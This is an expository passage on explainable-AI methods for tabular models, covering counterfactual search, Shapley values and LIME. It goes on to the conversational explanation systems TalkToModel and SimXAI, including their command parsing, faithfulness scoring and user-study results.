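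minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.5

where d measures the size of the change. For someone the lender has refused, the condition is f(x′) > 0.5 instead.

If d is the number of changed features, the search for the loan applicant is short. Removing her high income is one change, but it leaves her at 0.6, which is not a refusal. Removing her good credit history is also one change, and it takes her to 0.2, which is a refusal. Removing both also leads to a refusal, but that takes two changes. The answer is therefore that the lender would have refused the loan if she had had a poor credit history. Income is not part of this answer, even though every attribution above gives it a positive share.

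This is because the counterfactual depends on the cut-off that turns the probability into a decision, while the attributions explain only the probability. If the lender raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65, losing the high income would also mean refusal, but the attributions would not change.

Real applications have too many possible changes to try them all, especially when features such as income can take any value. A common approach is to drop the strict condition and minimise

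d(x, x′) + λ × [ f(x′) − t ]²

where t is a target probability on the other side of the cut-off. The program starts with a small λ, which favours small changes, and increases it until the prediction crosses the cut-off. For a neural network it can follow the slope of this expression towards a minimum. Tree models have no useful slope, so programs for them try out candidate changes or use other search techniques. In either case the program may stop at a change that works but isn't the smallest.

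Which change is smallest also depends on how the designer measures size. An extra $5,000 of income might count as a smaller change than another year in the same job under one measure but a larger one under another. Switching measures can therefore alter the program's recommendation even when the model stays the same.

Even with a fixed measure, several equally small changes may each alter the decision. At the higher cut-off of 0.65, the loan applicant has two counterfactuals, losing the income and losing the history. An explanation that gives only one could leave her thinking the other didn't matter. Glass-Box's users could ask for more counterfactuals, but people may not know others exist.

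The formula also doesn't require x′ to describe a possible person. A search might return a 25-year-old with 15 years of employment, or a change that makes the applicant younger. Designers can hold constant the features that people can't change and penalise combinations that rarely occur in the data, but each restriction is another choice that affects the answer. Even a realistic combination may be hard to achieve. The model would approve someone with neither advantage if they had a good credit history, but building one could take them years.

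### Running the model and approximating it

The figures for the loan applicant are exact because her model has only four possible inputs. With a larger model, the methods differ in how directly their answers come from the model.

| Method | High income | Good history | What the answer rests on in a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if query | Loss costs 30 points, still approved | Loss costs 70 points, refused | One run of the model |
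| Counterfactual search | Loss does not reverse the decision | Loss is the smallest change that does | One run confirms the reversal, but whether it is the smallest change depends on the search |
| Partial dependence | 15 points | 55 points | An average of many runs, over data that someone has chosen |
| Shapley, baseline with neither | 15 points | 55 points | An average of many runs, usually a sample of those needed |
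| Shapley, baseline lacking only high income | 30 points | 0 points | The same, with a different baseline |
| LIME | 20 points | 60 points | A simple formula fitted to a sample of runs |

Every method in the table runs the model, but only the what-if query returns a single model output unchanged, so one rerun can check it. An error in a Shapley value is harder to spot because checking it requires knowing the baseline and the rule for missing features. If the value was estimated by sampling, checking it also requires a much larger sample.

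The sampling error can be substantial. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people several times with both LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods gave somewhat different numbers on each run, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent. The comparison used one set of settings for each method and did not equalize the amount of computation, so a larger sample might narrow the gap.

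Patel also replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same while KernelSHAP's figure for age changed by more than almost any ordinary difference between runs. The order of the features hardly changed. A conversational system could therefore more safely say that age was among the top three features than say how many points it contributed.

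### How often attribution methods disagree

One early concern was that some explanations might barely depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on data with shuffled labels. A good explanation should change in both cases. Two popular methods for highlighting parts of images, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the random-weights check. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on the model and still misdescribe it. The survey lists no results from these checks for LIME or SHAP.

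Later researchers compared methods with each other. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed worried when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They did not mind LIME and SHAP giving different numbers, since the two use different scales. Krishna and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the parts of images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the word in fewer than a tenth of the top positions. Among the models of tabular data, disagreement was worse for credit applications with 20 features than for criminal records with seven, perhaps because 20 features can be ordered in more ways.

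Recent work on lending also found only partial agreement. In Pratama and Tseng's model of loan defaults, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. The feature that LIME ranked first, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng calculated the SHAP ranking from 100 applicants and the LIME ranking from 50, so some of the difference may come from the samples.

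Pratama and Tseng's system averaged the two methods' scores before passing the top features to a small language model, but the researchers came to doubt the averaging. If the two methods rank the features differently, the average produces a third ranking that neither supports, and it hides the disagreement from the reader. In the one explanation they checked in detail, the language model reversed the direction of three factors and left out the most important one, the size of the loan. A single case can't show how often this happens, but the averaged scores did not show the language model which directions were unreliable.

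Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to differences in how methods fill in missing features and how they handle interactions, and both differences were present in the loan example. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods use the same baseline and the same rule for missing features, and then measuring the sampling error, before treating a conflict as real. By that standard, the 0.15 and 0.30 for the applicant's income are answers to different questions. But a user who asks "How important was my income?" has not specified a baseline and probably doesn't know that the answer depends on one.

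An explanation also depends on which model is used, even when the predictions are the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, applied SHAP to pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two rankings of features had a correlation below 0.5. Most of these low correlations came from pairs of different types, such as a tree model and a linear one. Both explanations could be faithful, because models can reach the same label in different ways. Thackshanaramana argues that the advice given to rejected applicants would differ too, but did not test this.

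Selbæk and Hammer tested which method's output is closest to the model. They reasoned that a good description of how a model uses its features should let someone rebuild its predictions. For each method, they turned the output into one curve per feature, added the curves up and compared the totals with the model's predictions on new data. Across 13 datasets, SHAP accounted for 80% of the variation in the predictions, partial dependence for 70% and LIME for 54%. (A related method, accumulated local effects, reached 71%.) LIME's low score may be partly because the test had to convert its local formulas into curves for the whole dataset. When features were independent, partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP.

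There is also the risk of deliberate deception, since a developer can make methods that rely on perturbed inputs give misleading explanations.

TalkToModel compares several explanations and keeps the one that matches the model most closely, but a close overall match does not guarantee a correct answer to a particular question. When the four kinds of applicant are equally common, adding up the partial dependence effects reproduces about 94% of the variation in the loan model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer proved that no other sum of separate feature effects can do better when features are independent, as they are here. Yet this sum puts the effect of losing a high income at 15 points, while the actual effect for this applicant is 30 points.

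## TalkToModel: turning a question into a computation

A user of TalkToModel types a question in ordinary English, and the program determines which explanation method to run, on which records and with which numbers. Slack and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2023. TalkToModel works with classifiers that take tabular data, such as a random forest that scores loan applicants, but not with models that take free text.

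A language model translates the question into a short command in a small programming language that Slack and colleagues designed for this purpose. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, then runs the command on the target model and puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

### From question to command

TalkToModel translates the question "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" into the command `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. The first part selects the records of people over 35, and the second returns the three features that rank highest for them.

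A grammar defines which commands are valid. Some of its 24 operations select or edit records, some run the model or measure its accuracy, some call explanation tools such as feature attribution and counterfactual search, and others describe the data or define a term. The operations are the same for every dataset, but TalkToModel takes the rest of the grammar from the user's table. A command can refer only to features that are columns in the table and, for a column such as loan purpose, only to categories that occur in it. Because the grammar can't list every possible age or income, the program takes numbers from each question, including those written as words. In this example, the numbers are 3 and 35.

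A simpler chatbot would sort each question into one of a fixed set of types, which works badly when people combine requests. One test question, for example, was how likely some people mentioned earlier would be to count as good credit risks if they were not unemployed, and why. A fixed list would need a separate type for every combination like this, while a grammar can build the combination from parts.

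The commands also read a little like English. Slack and colleagues left out brackets, commas and anything else they could, because they found that language models translated questions into this form more accurately.

The language model has to learn the translation from examples, but a new dataset doesn't come with thousands of questions and their correct commands. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates by hand. One pairs the question "Explain the predictions on data with FEATURE greater than NUMBER" with the command `filter FEATURE greater than NUMBER and explain feature importance`. TalkToModel fills the placeholders with features and values from the user's table, which typically yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. It uses only two numbers per feature and takes few samples from templates with many placeholders, whose pairs would otherwise far outnumber the rest.

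In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) had users click on set questions instead of typing. They said this was partly to avoid processing about 40,000 phrases for each new dataset. Computers do most of this work, though, because the templates already exist and the program generates the pairs itself. Each new dataset does require another round of training.

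Slack and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune T5, an existing language model that turns one text into another. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task. They held back a tenth of the pairs to check progress, went through the rest 20 times, and kept the version that did best on the held-back pairs.

T5 writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and TalkToModel sets that probability to zero for any token the grammar doesn't allow next. After `filter age`, for example, the command must continue with a comparison such as "greater than". This technique, called guided decoding, ensures T5 produces only grammatical commands.

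A grammatical command doesn't necessarily match the question. `filter age greater than 3 and topk 3` is also grammatical, but it would report on everyone over the age of three. TalkToModel could likewise take "What if it was 105?" as a question about BMI when the user meant glucose. The command was valid because the number came from the user and BMI is a real column.

### Follow-up questions

After asking about patients over 30, a user may ask which features matter most "for these people". T5 receives only the current question, so it cannot determine which people the phrase refers to.

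Slack and colleagues dealt with this by adding two operations to the grammar. `Previous filter` stands for the last selection of records in the conversation, and `previous operation` stands for the last thing the program did with the selected records. When a question refers back to something, T5 only has to put the right placeholder in the command. The program then fills it in by searching the earlier commands.

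When the user says "these people", `previous filter` retrieves the condition that age is greater than 30. If the user then says "Now show me for people predicted incorrectly", they have named a new group but not repeated the request, which `previous operation` can supply. When the last filter was itself a `previous filter`, the program keeps going back through earlier filters until it has the whole chain. A user can therefore narrow a group over several questions, say to patients over 30 and then to those among them with a high BMI, and still call them "these people".

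Some dialogue systems track the conversation inside a neural network instead. Slack and colleagues considered explicit operations more dependable, which matters in high-stakes uses. Explicit operations also let a developer read the completed command and see how the program interpreted "these people".

However, the placeholders stand only for a group or a request, not for a single feature, which may be why the "it" in "What if it was 105?" caused trouble.

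### Running the command and wording the reply

To answer the question about people over 35, the program selects their records, gets feature attributions for them and combines these into a ranking for the group. It calculates many explanations in advance and stores them, so a reply typically takes less than two seconds.

Each operation has a template that turns its result into a sentence. In the published conversation, the user asks a similar question about patients over 30. The reply repeats the age condition and lists the top two features as glucose and "pedigree function", the dataset's name for the family-history score. If a command contains several operations, the program joins their templates into one reply.

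Slack and colleagues chose templates over a language model for writing the replies because a language model may add information that the tools never returned. They thought the range of operations would keep the replies from becoming repetitive. The errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues later counted suggest that the worry about added information was justified.

The templates also repeat the group and any changes to the data, so the user can catch a misread question, much as MYCIN's users could when it restated each WHY. They also include details that a language model might drop. For example, when a user asks what kinds of patient the model gets wrong, TalkToModel fits a small decision tree to the model's errors and lists its rules, with the number of patients behind each. In the published conversation, the model is wrong in 100% of cases under one rule, but the reply shows that the rule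 covers only two patients.

However, some of the wording in a reply comes from the designers rather than the tool. After giving BMI's average rank of 2.86, which the tool calculates, the template describes BMI as "highly important" for the predictions. The designers chose that phrase, and someone else might have reserved it for glucose.

### Choosing which explanation to show

TalkToModel answers a "what if" question by running the model again. For feature importance, it has to choose a method. Unless the user asks for a particular one, the program computes five attributions for a case and keeps the one that scores highest on a test of faithfulness. One comes from KernelSHAP, and the other four come from LIME with kernel widths of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.0. The kernel width affects how LIME weights altered copies of the case.

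The test assumes that if a feature matters, disturbing it should change the prediction. Slack and colleagues call their measure the fudge score:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m) |

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case x, and m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to disturb. Each εₙ is a list of small random numbers, one for each feature. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying m and εₙ entry by entry, which removes the noise from unmarked features. The fudge score is the average size of the change in the output over N random draws.

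To score an explanation φ, the program disturbs its top feature, then its top two together, and so on up to K features, and adds up the results:

Faith(φ) = Σ Fudge(f, x, top k features of φ), for k = 1 to K

K is half the number of features, rounded down, so it is 4 for the diabetes model. The top-ranked feature counts in all four terms and the fourth-ranked feature in only one, so an explanation generally scores best when it ranks the most influential features first.

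N is 10,000. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, which keeps the altered cases close to the original. The program can't add noise to a category such as loan purpose, so 30% of the time it replaces the value with one drawn from the same column.

If the scores are less than 0.01 apart, the program chooses the more stable explanation, the one whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly. It measures stability by the Jaccard similarity between the sets of top features before and after the change, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Comparing the attribution values directly would be unfair because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

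The two-input lending model has only two features, so K is 1 and only the top-ranked feature counts toward the score. Suppose again that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and that one applicant has a high income and a good history. The program redraws her history 30% of the time, and half of those draws give a poor one. Her probability therefore drops by 70 points 15% of the time, for a score of 0.105. Redrawing her income instead lowers it by 30 points 15% of the time, for a score of 0.045. An explanation that ranks history first therefore gets a better score than one that ranks income first.

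LIME and the Shapley values measured against an applicant with neither advantage both ranked history first. They tie at 0.105, although neither gave income the 30 points she would lose without it. The Shapley values measured against an applicant who lacked only the high income gave income those 30 points, but they ranked it first, so they would score 0.045 and lose.

So the score tests whether an explanation ranks influential features near the top, not how many points it gives each feature. TalkToModel ranks features by absolute value, so reversing every plus and minus in an explanation wouldn't change its score.

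*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) classes a measure of the same form, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), as a test of dependence, which checks whether disturbing the named features changes the output. Other tests check whether the attribution scores predict the size of the changes, or whether the prediction stays the same when only the remaining features change.

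These tests can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the third feature lowers the output by 2 and removing the fourth lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. An explanation that correctly reports each feature's individual effect ranks these two last. If the test removes the top two features together, that explanation scores worse than one that ranks these two first.

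The small noise creates another problem for models made of decision trees, such as the diabetes model. A tree's output changes only when a value crosses one of its cut-offs. If a tree splits patients at a glucose level of 125, noise this small will almost never push a patient at 140 below 125. This is true even if the software first rescales the data so that 0.05 means a twentieth of glucose's usual spread. Glucose could then score close to zero for this patient even though it determined the prediction.

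Slack and colleagues compared their selection rule with always using the same method. They used three datasets: diabetes, German credit and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting who will reoffend. The rule had the highest PGI on all three. On the diabetes data it reached 0.107, against 0.083 for SHAP and 0.072 for the best version of LIME. But PGI is so similar to the fudge score that picking the highest fudge score should almost automatically give a high PGI.

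A more independent check measures how much the prediction moves when the less important half of the features change, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 0.006 on the diabetes data, against 0.020 for the best single method. It also did best on COMPAS and roughly matched LIME on German credit. This is better evidence that the selection helps, although it tests only which features the explanation puts in each half.

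There was also a good reason not to choose one method in advance, because SHAP had a higher PGI than every version of LIME on the diabetes data but a lower PGI than every version on the other two datasets.

The program scores the candidate methods separately for each case, so two patients in the same conversation can get rankings from different methods. The replies in the published conversation don't name the method, so a user could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between patients.

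### How often the translation is right

To test the translation step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each dataset along with the correct commands. Online workers reworded each question eight times and rated whether the new versions kept the meaning, and the researchers removed the poor ones. That left about 150 to 200 questions per dataset. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the whole command exactly. The largest T5 model they tried, T5 Large, gave these results:

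| Dataset | All questions | Combinations of operations in the training data | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Slack and colleagues call this a high degree of accuracy, but 23% to 37% of the commands differed from the correct ones. Some of these may still have produced the right answer, since different commands can return the same result.

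The main weakness was new combinations, where accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets, although the COMPAS figure is uncertain because it rests on only 29 questions. This matters because the argument for using a grammar was that it could express combinations nobody had listed in advance. It can, but T5 often fails to find the right one. More templates might help a little. When the researchers retrained a smaller T5 on random subsets of the templates, accuracy rose with the number of templates, but the gains on new combinations began to level off.

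Slack and colleagues also tried GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. They placed 5 or 10 similar questions and their commands before each new question and relied on the model to continue the pattern. GPT-J got at most 45% of the commands right on any dataset. The smallest T5 did better on all three datasets with about a hundredth as many parameters. When GPT-J failed with ten examples, the examples usually contained every operation it needed, so a poor choice of examples was probably not the main cause. The researchers suggested that larger models might manage the task.

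Slack and colleagues recommend T5 Large and used it in their user study, but their public code defaults to the smallest T5. That model got 66.8% of the diabetes commands right, ten percentage points less than T5 Large. Anyone who tries the demo with the default settings is therefore using a weaker system than the study participants did.

Slack and colleagues also checked their grammar against the XAI question bank, leaving out questions about social context, such as what had happened to other users. They found a command for 30 of the remaining 31 questions.

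This count includes any question for which a suitable command exists, whether or not T5 would produce that command or the result would be a good answer. For a "why not" question, the command returns feature importances for the outcome that the model did not predict, instead of the kinds of answer that Liao and colleagues recommended. If a user asks how far a feature can move before the prediction changes, the program generates 100 counterfactuals and reports the smallest change among them. A smaller change outside those 100 might also alter the prediction, so the safe range may be narrower than the reply implies.

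### Healthcare workers try it against a dashboard

For the user study, Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists and dentists. All but two had no experience of machine learning or had only read about it online. Another 13 participants had graduate-level training in the field.

Each participant answered five questions about the diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with explainerdashboard, a popular program that offers much the same analyses through tabs and menus. The researchers provided a tutorial for each program and randomised the order. Every question was multiple choice and included the option "Could not determine". The researchers counted a question as completed if the participant chose any other answer.

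| | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Graduate-level training, TalkToModel | Graduate-level training, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 86.2% | 74.7% | 93.9% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy on completed questions | 91.8% | 66.1% | 100% | 62.5% |

The accuracy figures leave out the questions that people gave up on. If those count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. For the group with graduate-level training, the figures are about 94% and 46%. People took a median of 76.3 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

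Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer them, a user had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of individual predictions, find the patient and rank the features. With TalkToModel, the user could just type the question. Much of the difference between the two tools therefore seems to come from navigating the dashboard.

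Most of the healthcare workers found TalkToModel easier (82%) and faster (84%), felt more confident in their answers (78%) and said they would be more likely to use it in future (73%). Of the 13 participants with graduate-level training, 11 found it easier, but only 7 said they would be more likely to use it. One of them said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself" than get an answer within seconds. Slack and colleagues responded that future versions could show the raw data and charts alongside the answers.

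The group was reluctant despite having made no mistakes on the questions they completed with TalkToModel. One reason may be that a quick answer gives an expert little chance to notice a poor question or something strange in the data. These participants also reported similar confidence in their answers with both programs during the study, so they may not have realised how much better they were doing with TalkToModel.

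The program failed on only 6 of more than 1,000 messages, far fewer than the translation tests would suggest. This is likely partly because participants were given set questions and could reuse the wording. The program may do worse in real conversations. In a 2026 retest by Nguyen and colleagues, whose tasks included follow-up questions, 30 lay users got 59.0% of answers right with the original conversational layer and 92.1% with a replacement.

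### What the participants had to get right

Six of the study's ten questions were about feature importance, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. The study graded these answers against the explanation tool's ranking, so a participant who copied the ranking correctly would have got full marks even if it misdescribed the model. The other four questions asked for a count of the model's errors or for a prediction after a change to a patient's data. Anyone could confirm those answers from the records or by running the model.

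The study is therefore good evidence that people can get explanations more easily by asking for them, though it does not show that the explanations were true. Easier access is a benefit, particularly for the healthcare workers, who got only about half of the answers from the dashboard.

Mindlin and colleagues object that the study showed that users preferred chat but did not objectively assess whether they understood the model better. This is a little harsh, since accuracy and speed are objective measures, but they are right that users can look up a result without understanding the model.

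Their own experiment came closer to measuring that by having 200 lay people predict the outputs of a model that estimated income, before and after seeing explanations of other cases. One group chose questions from a list and got the answers in a chat window, while the other received all the explanations in a single report. The group that chose questions understood the model better afterwards, as measured by their predictions. Nobody typed anything, so the benefit didn't depend on free conversation.

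The size of any advantage also depends on what conversation is compared with. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared conversational help with a fixed set of questions and answers, and its preliminary results showed no significant difference on any of three performance measures. Conversation may have less of an advantage over a well-organised list of answers than over a dashboard in which users have to find the right tab.

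Kim and colleagues later tested whether the explanations were true by measuring how well they predicted the direction in which a change would move the model's output. TalkToModel scored 0.65 on its own three datasets, while the dashboard scored 0.57 and guessing would score 0.5.

Over five questions, the healthcare workers went, on average, from "somewhat agree" to "agree" when asked whether they trusted the system for understanding machine-learning models. The questions gave them no way to check whether its rankings were correct. Slack and colleagues warned that making models easier to question could give people without technical expertise a false sense of trust in those models.

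## SimXAI: letting a language model run the conversation

TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate each question into a command, and handles the rest with rules and templates. In SimXAI, Nguyen and colleagues have a language model run the whole conversation. The model chooses the calculation, works out what "it" refers to, prompts the user for missing details and writes the reply. The explanation tools stay the same. This should help with loosely worded questions, but a model that writes its own replies can also misstate a tool's result, which templates rarely do.

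### What hand-built intents cost

TalkToModel works only with tabular data. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel's design to three models that read text. One detects offensive tweets, one answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and one sorts lines of dialogue into types such as questions and requests. A user can ask which words made the model label a tweet offensive, or how to edit the tweet to change the label.

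InterroLang first matches each question to an intent, one of a fixed list of operations. It then fills in the intent's slots, such as which tweet the user means and how many words to list. If several intents score highly or a required slot is empty, it asks the user to clarify. The researchers trained the parser on 505 question-command pairs, partly handwritten and partly generated with ChatGPT. On questions that study participants typed, the best parser got 79% to 84% of commands exactly right.

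*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) skipped the training. It uses a single general-purpose language model both to interpret the questions and as the model being questioned. The first prompt lists every operation for the model to choose from, and the second gives a few examples of the chosen operation so that the model can fill in the details. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this two-step prompting got 88% of commands right, compared with 67% for guided decoding. The system still used templates to turn the results into replies, and the researchers did not test it with users.

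The same group then published *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,179 questions and commands covering 31 operations. They kept a fixed list of intents because they wanted the conversation to be as faithful as possible, and they thought an opaque model generating text freely could not achieve this. Their best parser, again with 70 billion parameters, got 93.8% of commands right, but requests with several details remained difficult. For "Top 3 important features for id 3!", none of the outputs they printed matched the correct command, and some named a method, such as LIME, that the user had not asked for.

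Every operation in such a system needs an intent, slots, example questions and usually a reply template. Even then, the system can fail to recognize a request for something it supports. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a user asks InterroLang how to change a text to get a different prediction. InterroLang replied that this was probably outside its expertise, although it has an operation for that. XAgent, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, told a user that a loan would be refused and then failed to recognize the question "Why?"

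In 2023, Feldhus and colleagues had proposed solving this by turning the operations into functions that a language model could call, so that the model could manage the dialogue itself.

### Eleven functions and a loop

SimXAI runs the conversation with an off-the-shelf language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 already trained to use tools. A tool-calling model receives a description of each available function. When a function would help, the model writes the function's name and arguments instead of a reply. Ordinary software then runs the function and passes the result back to the model.

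The 11 functions follow the XAI question bank. One returns a prediction, and the others cover questions such as "why", "why not", "what if" and how accurate the predictions are. Each has a short description in plain English. According to its description, the language model should call the counterfactual function when a user wants the smallest change that would produce a different prediction. The description also includes a sample question and lists the arguments, which are the case, the desired label and the number of suggestions.

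These descriptions don't mention any particular dataset. To use SimXAI with a new target model, a developer writes code connecting the functions to the existing explanation tools, but doesn't have to write question templates or retrain the language model.

For each message, SimXAI goes through these steps:

1. Decide whether the question needs a function. If not, answer from the language model's general knowledge.
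2. Choose a function.
3. Extract its arguments from the message and the dialogue.
4. If a required argument is missing, search the earlier dialogue for it. If it isn't there, ask the user.
5. Run the function.
6. Write a reply based on the question, the dialogue and the result.

When Nguyen and colleagues connected SimXAI to TalkToModel's tools, it handled "What if it was 105?" correctly. The language model had access to the previous question, which was about glucose, so it set glucose to 105 and reported that the prediction was still "no diabetes".

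The loop might still have missed the original mistake, because it asks for clarification when an argument is missing, and a BMI of 105 is wrong but not missing. Another risk is that the language model, in step 1, wrongly classifies a question about the target model as answerable from general knowledge. No tool then runs, so there is no output to compare with the reply.

### Testing the conversational layer

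Nguyen and colleagues tested how well SimXAI chose functions, preserved their results and used the earlier dialogue. The longer dialogues were about two target models, one that predicted the sentiment of texts and one that predicted heart rates.

| What the test measured | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right function | 462 single questions | 86% |
| | 26 questions in short dialogues | 88% |
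| | 40 questions in long dialogues about sentiment | 92.5% |
| | 31 questions in long dialogues about heart rate | 96% |
| Preserving the tool's result in the reply | Sentiment questions | 93.6% |
| | Heart-rate questions | 91.5% |
| Using the earlier dialogue coherently | Sentiment questions that depended on it | 90.9% |
| | Heart-rate questions that depended on it | 94.7% |

The function scores don't take the arguments into account, so TalkToModel's answer about a BMI of 105 would have counted as correct, because it ran the right kind of query on the wrong feature. Wang and colleagues had used a stricter measure for CoXQL, which required the whole command to match, and a parser built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.7%. The two tests used different questions, but the results are not evidence that SimXAI understands isolated questions better than a hand-built parser of the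 same size.

SimXAI scored higher in longer dialogues, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that context helped the model interpret questions. But SimXAI made only about three mistakes in the sentiment dialogues and one in the heart-rate dialogues. GPT-5.1 had also written these dialogues, in some cases with SimXAI's function descriptions in its prompt, so the questions may have fitted the functions unusually well.

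The researchers tested response-to-tool faithfulness on 71 question-answer pairs. They wrote the correct tool output for each question by hand and judged whether SimXAI's reply preserved it without adding unsupported claims. The error rates were 6.4% for sentiment and 8.5% for heart rate. With so few questions, the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower.

These rates sound low, but a conversation contains several answers. If each answer has the same chance of an error and errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers in a conversation are faithful to the tools is

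0.936¹⁰ ≈ 0.52 for sentiment, and 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41 for heart rate.

If errors were independent, between 48% and 59% of ten-answer conversations would contain at least one misstatement. They probably aren't independent, because one awkward feature could cause the same mistake several times, and the language model may repeat an error from earlier in the dialogue. Errors would then cluster, so more conversations would have none and some would have several. The average would still be 0.6 to 0.9 misstatements per ten answers.

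This counts only errors in wording. If errors in choosing the function and in wording the result are also independent, about 87% of answers pass both steps, and only about a quarter of ten-answer conversations contain neither kind of error. Some of the errors may be harmless, since the test counted a small unsupported remark the same as a reversed result.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge faithfulness. It agreed with the human judgments about 90% of the time, which they call promising. But people had judged 91.5% to 93.6% of the replies faithful, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with them at least as often. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that the model can detect unfaithful replies.

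### Replacing TalkToModel's conversational layer

For the user study, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 30 lay people and had each use two versions of TalkToModel, in random order. One had the original conversational layer and the other had SimXAI. Both used the same diabetes data, classifier and explanation tools. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions with each version.

| | Original layer | SimXAI |
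|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Wrong answers given | 100 | 19 |
| "Unable to answer" | 24 | 24 |
| Chat turns per participant | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Chat turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

Participants said equally often with both versions that they couldn't answer, so the improvement came from fewer wrong answers. With the original layer, they often chose an answer when they should have said they couldn't tell. They still rated the accuracy of its responses above neutral, at an average of 3.63 out of 5. SimXAI averaged 4.47, and 24 of the 30 participants preferred it overall.

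Because the tools were identical, the difference must come from the conversational layer, but it is less clear which part of the layer is responsible. SimXAI removes the grammar and the templates, but it also uses a newer language model that is larger than any of TalkToModel's parsers. Testing the old grammar with a modern 8-billion-parameter parser would have helped separate these effects. The CoXQL results suggest that such a parser could have closed some of the gap, at least for questions that don't depend on earlier ones.

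### Why 59.0% and not 91.8%?

In the original study by Slack and colleagues, healthcare workers using TalkToModel got 91.8% of their completed questions right. The later figure is much lower, and scoring doesn't explain the difference. Both figures leave out questions that participants said they couldn't answer. If those are counted as wrong, the figures are about 79% in the original study and 53.3% in the later one.

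The questions differed more between the two studies. A participant in the original study could type in the question about glucose and age unchanged, because it named both features and the patient. In the newer study, the instructions for a task gave the patient's ID, but the questions below them said "this patient". Anyone who copied only the question left out the ID and relied on the program to retain it. Some questions were deliberate follow-ups, such as what the prediction would be if "it" increased to a given value. TalkToModel's placeholders don't cover this kind of reference.

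The newer study also included requests that were less prominent in the original, such as those for the highest recorded value of a feature or the least important feature for a prediction. These may have been further from the templates T5 learned from.

Differences between the participants may have contributed too. Healthcare workers know what glucose and BMI are, and Slack and colleagues gave them a tutorial before they used each system. The two studies may also have used different parsers. Nguyen and colleagues say they followed the original configuration, but describe TalkToModel's parsers as ranging from 60 million to 6 billion parameters. If they ran the smallest T5, which the public code loads by default, their participants had a weaker system than the healthcare workers did.

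The original study counted only 6 failures in more than 1,000 messages, which is compatible with the newer result. The count covered messages that the program failed to resolve, so it may have missed confident answers about the wrong feature.

Each team tested TalkToModel on questions that suited its own system. TalkToModel probably does well when people ask complete questions in familiar wording, and badly when they talk as they would to a person. The newer study gives only overall accuracy, so it can't show how much of the gap came from follow-ups. Like the original, it mainly tested whether people could look things up.

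### Catching wording errors by rule

A developer who lets a language model write the replies can still check them against the tool's output. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) does this for short texts, each describing the four features with the largest SHAP values for one prediction.

The check starts with a language model, which extracts each feature's rank, sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and value in the data from the text. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. In one example about a student's chance of passing, the text contained all three kinds of error. It gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, presented weekend drinking as helpful although its SHAP value was negative, and swapped the ranks of going out and past failures.

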